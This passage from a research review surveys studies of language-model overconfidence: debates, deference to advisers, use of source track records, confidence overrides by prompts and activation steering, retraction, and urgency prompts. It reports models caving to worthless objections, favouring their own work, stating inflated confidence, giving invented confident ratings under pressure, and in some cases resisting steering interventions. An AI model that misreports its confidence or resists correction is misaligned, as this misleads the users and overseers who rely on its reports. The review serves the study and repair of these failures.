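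Researchers can measure overconfidence in these debates without knowing who won, because each debate has exactly one winner. Across 60 debates, the 120 confidence ratings of calibrated debaters must average 50%. The models averaged 72.9% after their opening speeches, before they had seen anything from the other side. They averaged 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. Their overconfidence therefore grew from 23 to 33 percentage points while their opponents argued against them.

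In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is slightly too strong for any single debate. Two card players who can't see each other's hands may both have good reason to expect to win. It can't happen often, though, if the players are calibrated. Suppose both sides are at 75% or higher in a fraction f of debates. Half of those ratings belong to losers. Even if every other debate has exactly one such rating and it always belongs to the winner, the share of these high ratings that win is at most

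1 / (1 + f)

For calibrated debaters, this has to be at least 75%, so f can't exceed one third. The observed figure was nearly twice that.

The debaters also had little private information. By the closing round, each had seen every speech except its opponent's latest. A debater that rates its chances right after writing a speech, before reading the reply, may overestimate them, though a rational debater would allow for the reply it hadn't seen.

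The researchers then had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable. Average confidence started at 64.1% and rose to 75.2%. In another version, they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. Average confidence was 50.0% after the opening speeches and 57.1% after the closing ones.

Telling a model its true success rate, one of the demonstrations of unreliability defined earlier, worked well here. If we use the debates without the 50% figure as the "before" measurement, the persistence share is zero after the opening speeches and 0.28 after the closing ones (7.1 points out of 25.2). Some of the overconfidence returned over two rounds of argument, but most of the correction lasted.

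Both parts of that result have a weaker interpretation. The models may simply have repeated the "50%" in their instructions, and the experiment didn't test whether they would also repeat a false figure, such as 30%. Part of the later rise may have come from debaters that started too low. Gemini 2.0 Flash opened at an average of 36%, and the spread of the ratings narrowed over the debate. The models were also playing advocates, so a high rating may have been part of the role, even though they gave it in private.

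### Holding on and giving way

The debaters' confidence rose under opposition, but chatbots are also known for abandoning correct answers as soon as a user objects. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* offers an explanation of how the same model can do both.

In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B answered questions with two options, such as which of two latitudes was correct for a particular town. The researchers recorded the model's calibrated token-probability confidence in its first answer, then asked again. The second time, the first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx", and a fictitious adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no opinion. The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%.

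When Gemma received no advice and could see its first answer, it never changed that answer, and its confidence ended up 21 percentage points higher than an ideal observer's would have been. When the answer was hidden, its confidence almost exactly matched the ideal observer's. Seeing its own answer therefore raised the model's confidence, even though the answer contained no new information about the town.

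Copying doesn't fully explain why Gemma kept its answers. In another test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes showed it a wrong answer as its own. It abandoned these wrong answers 74.5% of the time, but abandoned its real answers, which were always right, only 8.8% of the time. So Gemma was still taking the question into account.

Opposing advice had the reverse effect. With the first answer hidden, it moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it would have moved an ideal observer's. Agreeing advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. An ideal observer would give up its answer only if the adviser's accuracy was higher than its own confidence, since for confidence p and accuracy a,

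p(1 − a) < (1 − p)a exactly when p < a

Gemma switched at far higher levels of confidence than that.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On a question with two possible answers, an adviser with 50% accuracy does no better than chance, so a model should ignore its advice. Yet Gemma usually deferred to such an adviser unless its own confidence was above 77%.

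The two tendencies can coexist because one depends on the model seeing its own answer and the other on being contradicted, and their effects on confidence roughly add up. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 60% of the time disagrees. An ideal observer's confidence would fall 7 points, to 73%. With its answer hidden, Gemma would overreact by a factor of 2.58 and drop to about 61%. With its answer visible, it would still overreact, by a factor of about 2.0, and lose 15 points, but it would gain 21 points from seeing the answer and end up at about 86%. Someone who saw only the final figure would call the model stubborn and miss the overreaction. These figures are a rough illustration, because both factors are averages over many questions and levels of accuracy.

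When advice opposed its answer, Gemma gave up the answer 85% of the time if the answer was hidden and 39% if it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview also held on to visible answers. GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice as well, but the researchers couldn't check o1-preview for this because they had no access to its probabilities.

The same boost might explain why confidence rose in the debates and in the Claude Sonnet models' coding runs, since in both the model saw more and more of its own output. This remains a guess, because the debate study didn't test models with their own speeches hidden.

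The two tendencies need different remedies. Hiding a model's earlier answer from it would remove the boost, but the model could still be swayed by any objection, including one from a source known to be worthless.

### Sources with a stated record

Objections and documents in the prompt can be wrong, and the model's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are. *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* (2025) measured confidence from output probabilities on open-ended questions. Correct information in the prompt raised accuracy and confidence, but misleading information often led to wrong answers with high confidence. A model that can't detect a bad source from its confidence needs other information about the source, such as how accurate it has been in the past.

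Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 could answer correctly, and added a claim in favor of a tempting wrong answer. The prompt stated how often the source of the claim had been right on previous questions. As that percentage rose, the models adopted the wrong answer more often.

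This can be rational even though the answer is wrong. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives 90% to its own answer and 5% to the source's. If the source is right 50% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly, the model's answer is still twice as likely to be correct as the source's. If the source is right 80% of the time, the source's answer is twice as likely. The case for switching was weaker in the experiment than in this example, because the researchers chose the most tempting wrong option, which an unreliable source would pick more often than other wrong options.

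A model that resists bad claims isn't necessarily good at judging sources. In half of the cases in a further test, the claim was correct and the model's own answer was wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's claim 21% of the time and a claim from a trustworthy source, such as a textbook or an expert, 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus mostly kept its own answer whoever disagreed, while Sonnet followed a trusted source almost every time, whether or not the source was correct.

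Prompting the models not to defer to users also made them less likely to accept corrections from good sources. Shapira and colleagues found the same link in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They identified 1,000 weights that supported deference to users and set them to zero. The models then deferred less, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections. Their general abilities hardly changed. At least in these two models, accepting corrections and being misled partly depend on the same weights.

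### Knowing a record without using it

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested separately whether a model knows which source has the better record and whether that knowledge affects its choice, since a change of answer alone doesn't distinguish the two. In their test, two sources disagreed about a fact such as an item's location. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight, no better than chance. The researchers asked the model in one request which source had the better record, and in another which account it would support. They then swapped the two records and measured how much the choices changed. A model that always sided with the source with the better record would score 100 points.

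| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could identify the better source, but some hardly used that information. GPT-5.4 gave very little weight to the sources' records, though it did respond to other evidence. Its choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether reports came from independent observations.

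The researchers tried to increase that weight in three Qwen models. When they restated the relevant facts just before the choice, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 point to 26 in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Organizing the same facts into a table added little. When a general rule for weighing evidence followed the table, the effect rose to about 65 points in both models. In Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point with every prompt.

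The same gap could exist for a model's own record, which it might recite correctly while still acting on its old confidence.

Using a track record also means adjusting to it by the right amount. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check it or pay for a backup. Each scenario fully specifies its rules and costs, so the best choice can be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 57% to 82%.

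Most of the models responded to a partner's failure. In 36 pairs of otherwise matched histories, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed their decisions whenever they should have, and only then. But Sonnet made the best choice in both histories in only 86% of pairs.

In one scenario, the best policy was to keep an ordinary contract after the partner succeeded and switch to a performance-based contract after it failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance-based contract after a success and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to become more cautious after a failure, but they were too cautious in both cases.

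They also paid for tests that weren't worth the cost. Gemini tested the partner in 26 of 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to, and Sonnet did so in 29. Of the 108 unnecessary tests across all the models, 61 couldn't have improved any later decision. In 24 of the more specialized scenarios, Chu and Huang also told the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence. This corrected some mistakes but caused new ones, so faulty estimates of the partner's reliability were only part of the problem.

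### Other people's records and the model's own

The evidence is mixed on whether models discount someone else's poor record more readily than their own. GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its confidence after failing about half of the contracts it accepted, whereas GPT-6 Sol always sided against a source that had failed half the time. This contrast suggests that they do, but it compares different models from different years. Against this, Gemma deferred to an adviser even though it had information showing that the adviser was no better than chance, and several Qwen models ignored the records of outside sources altogether.

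The prompts also stated an outside source's accuracy as a percentage or a count, whereas GPT-4.1 had to work out its own success rate from a long transcript. The debaters' average confidence matched their odds as soon as Prasad and Nguyen stated those odds as a plain number, and XCONF worked almost as well with another model's record. How clearly a record is presented may therefore matter more than whose record it is.

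None of these studies gave a model the same poor record twice, once as its own and once as someone else's. The contract experiment could do this with little extra work by showing a model the same transcript of nine contracts under two labels, "your earlier attempts" and "another model's attempts", and asking how likely the model that made them is to complete the next task. If the estimate were lower under the second label, that would mean the model was judging its own record more leniently. If both estimates stayed near 90%, the problem would be extracting a success rate from the transcript.

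## What happens when the confidence signal is overridden?

A developer can override a model's confidence, for example by rewriting the prompt or changing the model's activations while it runs. Unlike showing the model that its confidence is misleading, neither method requires the model to learn from its record.

An override can change either what the model reports about its confidence or what it does, such as whether it answers, stops or takes an answer back. Suppose a medical assistant states 95% confidence in a wrong diagnosis, and an override lowers the figure to 55%. A clinic that checks the figure will send the case to a doctor. But if the assistant sends its answers straight to patients, the wrong diagnosis still goes out, so the lower figure may not help.

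### Presenting the answer as the user's

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each labeled as coming from the user or the assistant (the model itself). Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether this label affects the model's confidence in an answer. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and put each of the four options in turn into either the assistant's message or the user's. Then they asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

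This test used the chat versions of six open models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen3 4B and 30B, and Gemma 3 4B and 27B). Every model was more confident in an answer when it appeared as the model's own. The table gives averages for three ways of measuring confidence. The last column is for the base models, before the training that turns them into assistants.

| Measure | Extra confidence in "own" answers | ECE, own answer | ECE, user's answer | ECE, base model |
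|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 15.8 points | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.096 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.393 |
| Worded scale, "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.340 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 26% is the average bias on the worded scale, in percentage points. On that scale, the bias ranged from 2.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 46.1 points in Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 had a bias of 8 to 22 points, depending on the measure. The bias also appeared on school mathematics, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without answer options, averaging between 8 and 20 points.

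This override changes only the confidence the model reports. The answer was already fixed when the model rated it, so accuracy could not change. A developer could do the same by copying the model's answer into a user message and asking for a rating there.

The models were still overconfident after the change. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's four ratings should add up to 100%. They totaled 198% to 315% for the model's "own" answers, depending on the measure, and 135% to 243% for the user's.

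A model that rated every option at 25% would have a Brier score of 0.188. With the answers in the user's message, the six models averaged 0.181 on the worded scale, 0.208 for the probability of "true" and 0.352 for stated percentages. On average, the improved ratings were little better than a constant 25%, and often worse. Individual models differed widely. On the worded scale, the two Qwen3 models scored about 0.06 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.353.

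The two versions differed in more than the apparent author. The user version put the question, the answer and the request for a rating into one message, and asked about "the answer" instead of "your answer". Kim and Kang showed that such changes in wording can matter a lot, so they may explain part of the gap. Still, the answer was visible in both versions, so the 21-point boost from showing Gemma 3 12B its own answer can't fully explain the gap.

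The user's message here only listed an answer, without claiming that it was right, so the model had no opinion to defer to. The result is therefore consistent with the evidence that models give way to users who disagree with them.

### Asking for bugs instead of success

A prompt can also change what the model looks for before it gives a rating. Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy of a model review finished patches, and also tried telling it to look for bugs and ways the patch could fail before estimating the patch's chance of success. With that instruction, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5.

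One task was to make a library website show a missing identifier. The patch added a single plausible line, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer with the bug-finding prompt found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

GPT-5.2 Codex's score improved because it lowered its estimates almost uniformly, not because of insights like this. The estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and by 12 on patches that failed, while its AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Subtracting a constant from every estimate would have improved the score as much. Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from stated confidence to observed success, lowered the ECE to 0.01 without a new prompt.

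Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failing ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 5 and 18 points, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57. These two models may have found more faults in the failing patches, but with only 100 tasks, neither difference was statistically significant.

The prompt raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 and did not change the patches. It helps only if someone uses the lower estimate to reject a patch or check it by hand.

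Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether models favour their own work. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than those from other companies' models, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models favoured the patches that worked most often, so GPT's preference may partly reflect quality rather than a bias towards its own answers. The reviewers were overconfident whoever had written the patch.

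### Paying a model to abstain

Neither of these prompts changed what the model did. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to change whether the model answers at all. They asked it to rate its confidence in each answer and told it the payoffs would be +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". Their prompt also listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

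With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is at least 70%, because at 70% the expected score for answering (0.7 − 0.3) equals the 0.4 for abstaining.

The main test used PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. The table compares the prompt with a plain request for an answer. The numbers are per 1,000 questions, calculated from the published rates.

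| Model | Plain: right | Plain: wrong | I-CALM: right | I-CALM: wrong | I-CALM: withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 453 | 517 | 364 | 200 | 436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 555 | 444 | 479 | 227 | 294 |
| Llama 3 8B | 305 | 658 | 217 | 230 | 553 |

GPT-5 mini gave 317 fewer wrong answers and 89 fewer right ones. Its accuracy hardly changed when its best guesses were counted, so the prompt affected which answers it gave, not how much it knew. Its confidence had an ECE of 0.104, compared with 0.172 when the model stated it without the payoffs and principles.

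The models still answered too often given the payoffs. If a calibrated model answers only when it is at least 70% confident, at most 30% of its answers should be wrong. GPT-5 mini got 36% of its answers wrong, Gemini 32% and Llama 52%. A model that refused every question would have earned 400 points per 1,000, more than GPT-5 mini's 338, Gemini's 369 or Llama's 208. But all three did far better than under the plain prompt, where GPT-5 mini and Llama would have lost points.

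GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions with the full prompt. When one part of the prompt was removed at a time, it answered 76% without the payoffs, 68% without the principles, and 25% without the request for a confidence rating. Removing that request also made its abstentions less well targeted. So asking the model to report its confidence changed how it acted, at least when it reported and acted in the same reply.

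Zong and colleagues compared their prompt with a simpler method that ranks all the model's answers by its stated confidence and gives only the highest-ranked ones, keeping the number of answers the same. The simpler method did slightly better for GPT-5 mini, with 32% of the answers wrong compared with 36% for the prompt. The model's stated confidence therefore contained useful information that its own decisions had not used. For Llama, the prompt did better, with 52% wrong compared with 57%.

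Zong and colleagues also found that the reward for abstaining affected GPT-5 mini's behaviour far more than the size of the penalty. In Wang and colleagues' study, abstaining earned nothing, which might help explain why the models they tested kept answering whatever the penalty. The two studies used different questions and prompts, though, so this is only a possible explanation.

Overriding the action can also go too far. When the prompt merely told Llama to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, Llama answered 0.2% of the questions. Its confidence then had almost no influence on the outcome, but it answered too few questions to be of much use.

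### Ten components that inflate the number

Researchers with access to a model's internals can change the confidence signal more directly. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce inflated confidence ratings. They worked mainly with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

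They first needed a measure of the model's inclination towards a high rating, before it wrote one. They took the raw scores that the model gave to possible ratings and calculated

mean score of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − mean score of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

Next, they took questions the model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the correct one, and reran the rating step. They kept the cases where the replacement sharply lowered this measure, meaning the model had been confident in a wrong answer and was much less confident in the right one.

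The two runs differ only in the answer, so Zhao and colleagues could trace which internal differences led to the different ratings. Each layer of a model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block that processes each token further. They estimated how much each connection between these components contributed. About 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections were enough to preserve at least 70% of the effect. Removing them reduced the tendency towards a high rating by 74% to 79%.

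Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components for one question set were also in the top ten for the other two, so they probably aren't specific to one kind of question.

Finally, the researchers changed the top ten components at the last token before the rating. One method replaced each component's activation with its average across the runs with substituted answers. The other, activation steering, subtracted part of the average difference between the two kinds of run. The table shows the effect on Llama across all PopQA questions, including those it answered correctly.

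| Change to Llama-3.2-3B | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering, strength 0.3 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Replacement with average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

The best steering strength reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 and that of a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.647 to 0.068. The gains on MMLU were smaller, with Qwen's ECE falling from 0.281 to 0.188 at best.

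In the last rows of the table, raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 improved the ECE but worsened the Brier score. The Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so confidence must have separated them less well at the stronger setting. Zhao and colleagues did not report AUROC, which would have measured this decline directly.

Platt scaling reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA to 0.008 and beat the best internal change in all four comparisons the paper reports. Zhao and colleagues did not set out to beat such methods, and their results matter more as evidence that these components help produce the inflated number.

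The components seem to respond more to whether the answer is the one the model chose than to whether it is true. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the correct "politician", the equivalent "political leader", the wrong but plausible "priest" or the absurd "board game". Across such cases in Qwen, all four kinds of replacement lowered the inclination towards a high rating by similar amounts, between 7.7 and 8.7 on the measure above. The bias towards answers in the assistant's message also suggests this.

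But the researchers had chosen cases where the correct answer lowered confidence, so the similarity may not hold for other questions. In another group of cases, where the correct answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different. So Qwen's ratings can respond to the truth in some cases, through other parts of the model.

All of these changes came after the model had answered, so they could not affect accuracy. The researchers also did not test whether a model would withhold its answer after its rating was lowered. Steering Gemma along a direction specific to stated confidence did change how often it abstained, as described earlier, so an internal override can affect whether a model answers, although a change made just before the number appears might not.

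### Holding evidence of error while stating high confidence

If stated confidence responds mostly to having chosen an answer, information about whether the answer is right may be elsewhere in the model. Miao and Ungar fitted probes for accuracy and stated confidence and found that the two directions were almost at right angles, which supports this idea.

To see what this could mean for feedback, suppose that evidence of failure moves the model's activations a distance d along the accuracy direction. The reading along the confidence direction then changes by

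d × cosine similarity

With a similarity of 0.04, the upper limit for Qwen2.5-7B, this is 4% of d. The model's internal estimate of its accuracy could drop a lot while the number it states hardly changes. A persistence share near 1 would then show only that the evidence had not changed the stated number, and the model might still have registered the evidence internally.

No one has shown that this happens after feedback, and there are reasons for caution. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so unrelated directions would be expected to have low similarity. Two readings can also rise and fall together across questions even if their directions are perpendicular, because the questions that move activations along one direction may also move them along the other. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity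 and found them about as far apart as random sets.

When they instead compared the difference in average activations between high and low confidence with the difference between high and low accuracy, the result depended on the prompt. If the model only had to rate its chance of solving a problem, the two directions were partly aligned, with a similarity of up to +0.26. If it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this reasoning contamination. However, the combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned about anything. The change may therefore have come from the instruction to solve the problem rather than from reasoning.

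Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy signal to correct the stated number, in two stages:

1. A probe reads the activations at the end of the question and predicts how often the model will answer it correctly. A correction fitted on separate questions calibrates this prediction.
2. The researchers have already measured how stated confidence changes with steering strength. They use this relationship in reverse to find the strength that should make the model state the probe's figure, and steer by that amount.

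Each question therefore gets its own push, up or down. On mathematics problems, expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. These are base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may organize the two signals differently. Directions taken from the base models also changed the stated confidence of the corresponding chat models.

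The method shows that better information was available inside these models, but it took the probe to extract it. A developer could show users the probe's figure and get the same benefit without steering.

The researchers had the model solve problems and rate its confidence in separate runs because steering confidence while the model solved a problem also affected its answer. Accuracy fell as the steering got stronger, even though the steering was meant to change only the reported confidence.

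### Making a model take its answer back

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied retraction, where a model acknowledges without prompting that the answer it just gave is wrong. They changed a signal that affects whether the model retracts.

The researchers kept only wrong answers that the model had the information to reject. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton" but give a different birthplace when asked about her separately. The researchers also kept a set of correct answers, and let the model continue writing after both kinds.

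The models seldom retracted their wrong answers. On questions like the one about politicians, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of them, Olmo 2 7B 13% and Qwen2.5-7B 11%. When asked to name the child of a little-known parent, the models retracted 15%, 2% and 3%, respectively.

Yang and Jia trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, using different question sets from those they tested on. On the test questions, the probe's output predicted whether a model would retract an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. They call this output the model's momentary belief. During generation, it often conflicted with what the same model said when they asked it about the facts separately.

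One experiment tested whether this signal causes retraction by steering the activations at only the last token of the answer. Steering towards "incorrect" made all three models retract more than 70% of all their answers. Steering towards "correct" reduced retraction almost to zero.

Some of the effect arose because Llama, without steering, usually ended its reply straight after the answer and so wrote nothing that could contradict that answer. In a further test, the researchers added the word "is" after the answer to force the model to continue. The table gives Llama's results on the politician-type questions.

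| Steering | Stopped straight after the answer | Wrong answers retracted, with "is" added | Retractions that were justified, with "is" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 57% | 83% |
| Towards "incorrect" | 0.2% | 97% | 50% |
| Towards "correct" | 99% | 32% | 98% |

Without steering, adding "is" raised retraction from 26% to 57%, but it made no difference on the questions about parents. Steering changed the outcome further, so it did more than keep the model writing.

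The override did not make Llama better at recognizing its mistakes. When it was steered towards "incorrect", half of the answers it retracted were right. The steering lowered its confidence in nearly all its answers, much as GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad patches alike. Using a separate probe to decide which answers to steer made the retractions more selective. Llama then retracted 74% of its wrong answers, and 81% of the answers it retracted were wrong.

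The push may not have acted on confidence as other studies measure it. Yang and Jia distinguish belief from uncertainty, and found that uncertainty predicted retraction much less well than belief did. A model could give an answer a low probability because many other answers were possible, and still have an internal signal that marks it as correct. Lowering that probability might not make the model retract the answer.

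### After the override ends

An override would be more useful if its effect lasted after a developer switched it off. None of the studies reviewed here measured whether confidence, or the decisions that depend on it, stayed changed afterward.

The retraction experiment comes closest to showing an effect that lasts after the override ends. Steering the model at one token affected what it wrote over many later ones. Yang and Jia traced this mainly to the information that attention heads retrieve from the answer. When they copied only that information from a steered run into an unsteered one, Llama retracted 98% of its wrong answers on the politician-type questions, about as many as with full steering. On the questions about parents, it retracted 56% with copying and 82% with full steering. But the altered information stays in the model's working memory until the end of the reply, so the effect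 doesn't outlast its cause.

A model may also resist an override while the override is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards irrelevant subjects, such as body positions during a question about probability. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B announced a mistake, started again and gave a better answer, although the steering continued. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. When the researchers turned the steering off but left the off-topic text in place, Llama-3.3-70B corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases. This suggests that text written under an override can keep shaping a reply after the override ends, though the study did not test confidence.

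The same could happen with confidence. The effect of a prompt or steering should vanish in a new conversation, but within the same one, the model could still copy its low ratings and refusals from earlier questions. A researcher could test this by overriding confidence for ten questions, removing the override, and asking ten more, leaving the earlier ratings in some conversations and deleting them from others. If confidence stayed low only where the ratings remained, the model would be copying them. If it returned to its old level in both cases, a developer would have to apply the override to every request.

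## Do time limits and other deployment pressures make miscalibration worse?

An override changes a model's confidence on purpose, but ordinary working conditions may change it by accident. A doctor may want an answer before the patient leaves the room, or a company may cap the model's reasoning to save money. People in a hurry may panic or skip a check. A language model doesn't panic, so time pressure has to work through the text the model reads, the amount it computes, or what happens to its answer afterwards. The phrase covers four different conditions:

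- The prompt contains urgent wording, but the model can still reason for as long as it likes.
- The model has a smaller reasoning budget, meaning fewer tokens to reason with before it answers. The prompt need not mention a hurry.
- A real clock runs while the model works, and a late answer loses some or all of its value.
- Pressure builds up during a task, for example as the remaining time shrinks.

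Each of these can change accuracy as well as confidence, and the overconfidence gap depends on both:

change in gap = change in confidence − change in accuracy

If a time limit lowers a model's accuracy from 70% to 60% and its confidence from 90% to 85%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 20 to 25 points, even though the model is less confident. An experiment therefore has to measure both to show whether miscalibration got worse.

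### Urgent wording

In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 2,017 questions on common sense, school mathematics and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The models answered each question with a normal prompt and again with an added sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now. Please give me the answer quickly!!!"

The urgent sentence shortened replies by an average of 10.6% on common sense, 8.4% on mathematics and 5.5% on GPQA. Accuracy hardly changed on the first two sets and rose on GPQA, the hardest of the three.

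| Model | GPQA accuracy, normal | GPQA accuracy, urgent | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1% | 28.3% | −1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.9% | 34.3% | −7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.0% | 49.3% | −6.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 48.2% | 52.1% | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 33.8% | 38.0% | −0.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 59.5% | 62.4% | −7.5% |

The paper counts five of the six models as improving, but the raw scores rose for all six. It seems to have swapped the accuracy and token changes for Llama 3.1 8B. Only three of the gains are larger than half a point. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so even the largest gain is about eight questions.

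Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest that urgency makes models reason more efficiently. This explanation doesn't fit the distilled DeepSeek model very well, since it gained the most accuracy while shortening its replies by less than 1%.

They did not measure confidence. If confidence stayed the same, the three largest gains would have narrowed the overconfidence gap by 3 to 4 points. But the urgent sentence may have changed confidence too. In Saxena and Upadhyay's experiment, one uninformative sentence of doubt changed the rate at which models called a tool by 20 points or more.

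De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, recorded models' stated confidence under urgent wording. They used recordings of 51 people who read neutral sentences aloud with one hand in cold or warm water. A simple classifier could detect pain slightly better than chance from the sound of the voices (AUROC 0.62), but not from the transcripts (0.49). Seven models read transcripts such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks" and had to rate the speaker's pain from 1 to 10 or abstain. The right response was to abstain. With ordinary prompts, six models abstained at least 99% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B abstained 91% of the time.

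The researchers then tried nine pressure prompts, with three wordings for each of three situations. In the first, a doctor needed a rating immediately. In the second, the patient was in significant pain, according to the intake notes. In the third, the user suggested a rating of 8. Only the doctor's request involves time, and the only wording of it printed in the paper also forbids the model to abstain. A model that gave a number may therefore have done so because of that instruction rather than the urgency.

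The table gives the results for the doctor's request. The last column is a share of all trials, including those where the model abstained.

| Model | Abstained, average | Abstained, by wording | Mean confidence when it answered | Answered with at least 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 29% to 100% | 16% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 14% to 92% | 63% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 29% to 45% | 77% | 53% |
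| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 90% to 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 0% to 45% | 76% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 92% to 100% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 18% to 100% | 27% | 1% |

For three models, abstention varied by more than 70 percentage points with the wording. GPT-5.2's abstention dropped to 18% with one wording. The drop disappeared with a second wording and was smaller with the third, where the average implies that GPT-5.2 abstained about 53% of the time. De and Pavuluri's statement that the drop did not recur with the other two wordings is therefore only partly right.

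The most common pain level was 1, which applied to 46.9% of the recordings. A model that sees only the transcript can't expect to do better than always answering 1, so it should be right at most about 47% of the time. Gemini's mean confidence of 77% was therefore at least 30 points too high. GPT-5.2 was probably underconfident. In a related test that changed the patient's described ethnicity, it gave a rating of 1 every time, and that answer warrants more than 27% confidence.

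These results don't show that urgency raised the models' confidence, because the models almost never answered under ordinary prompts, which left little earlier confidence to compare. Urgency did change how often users received confident, invented answers. Gemini never gave them under ordinary prompts but did so in 53% of trials under urgency, so tests using only ordinary prompts would have missed the problem. The effect also depended on the kind of pressure. When the user suggested a rating of 8, Gemini gave a confident score in only 10% of trials, compared with 42% for GPT-4o mini and 99% for Llama.

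### Less room to reason

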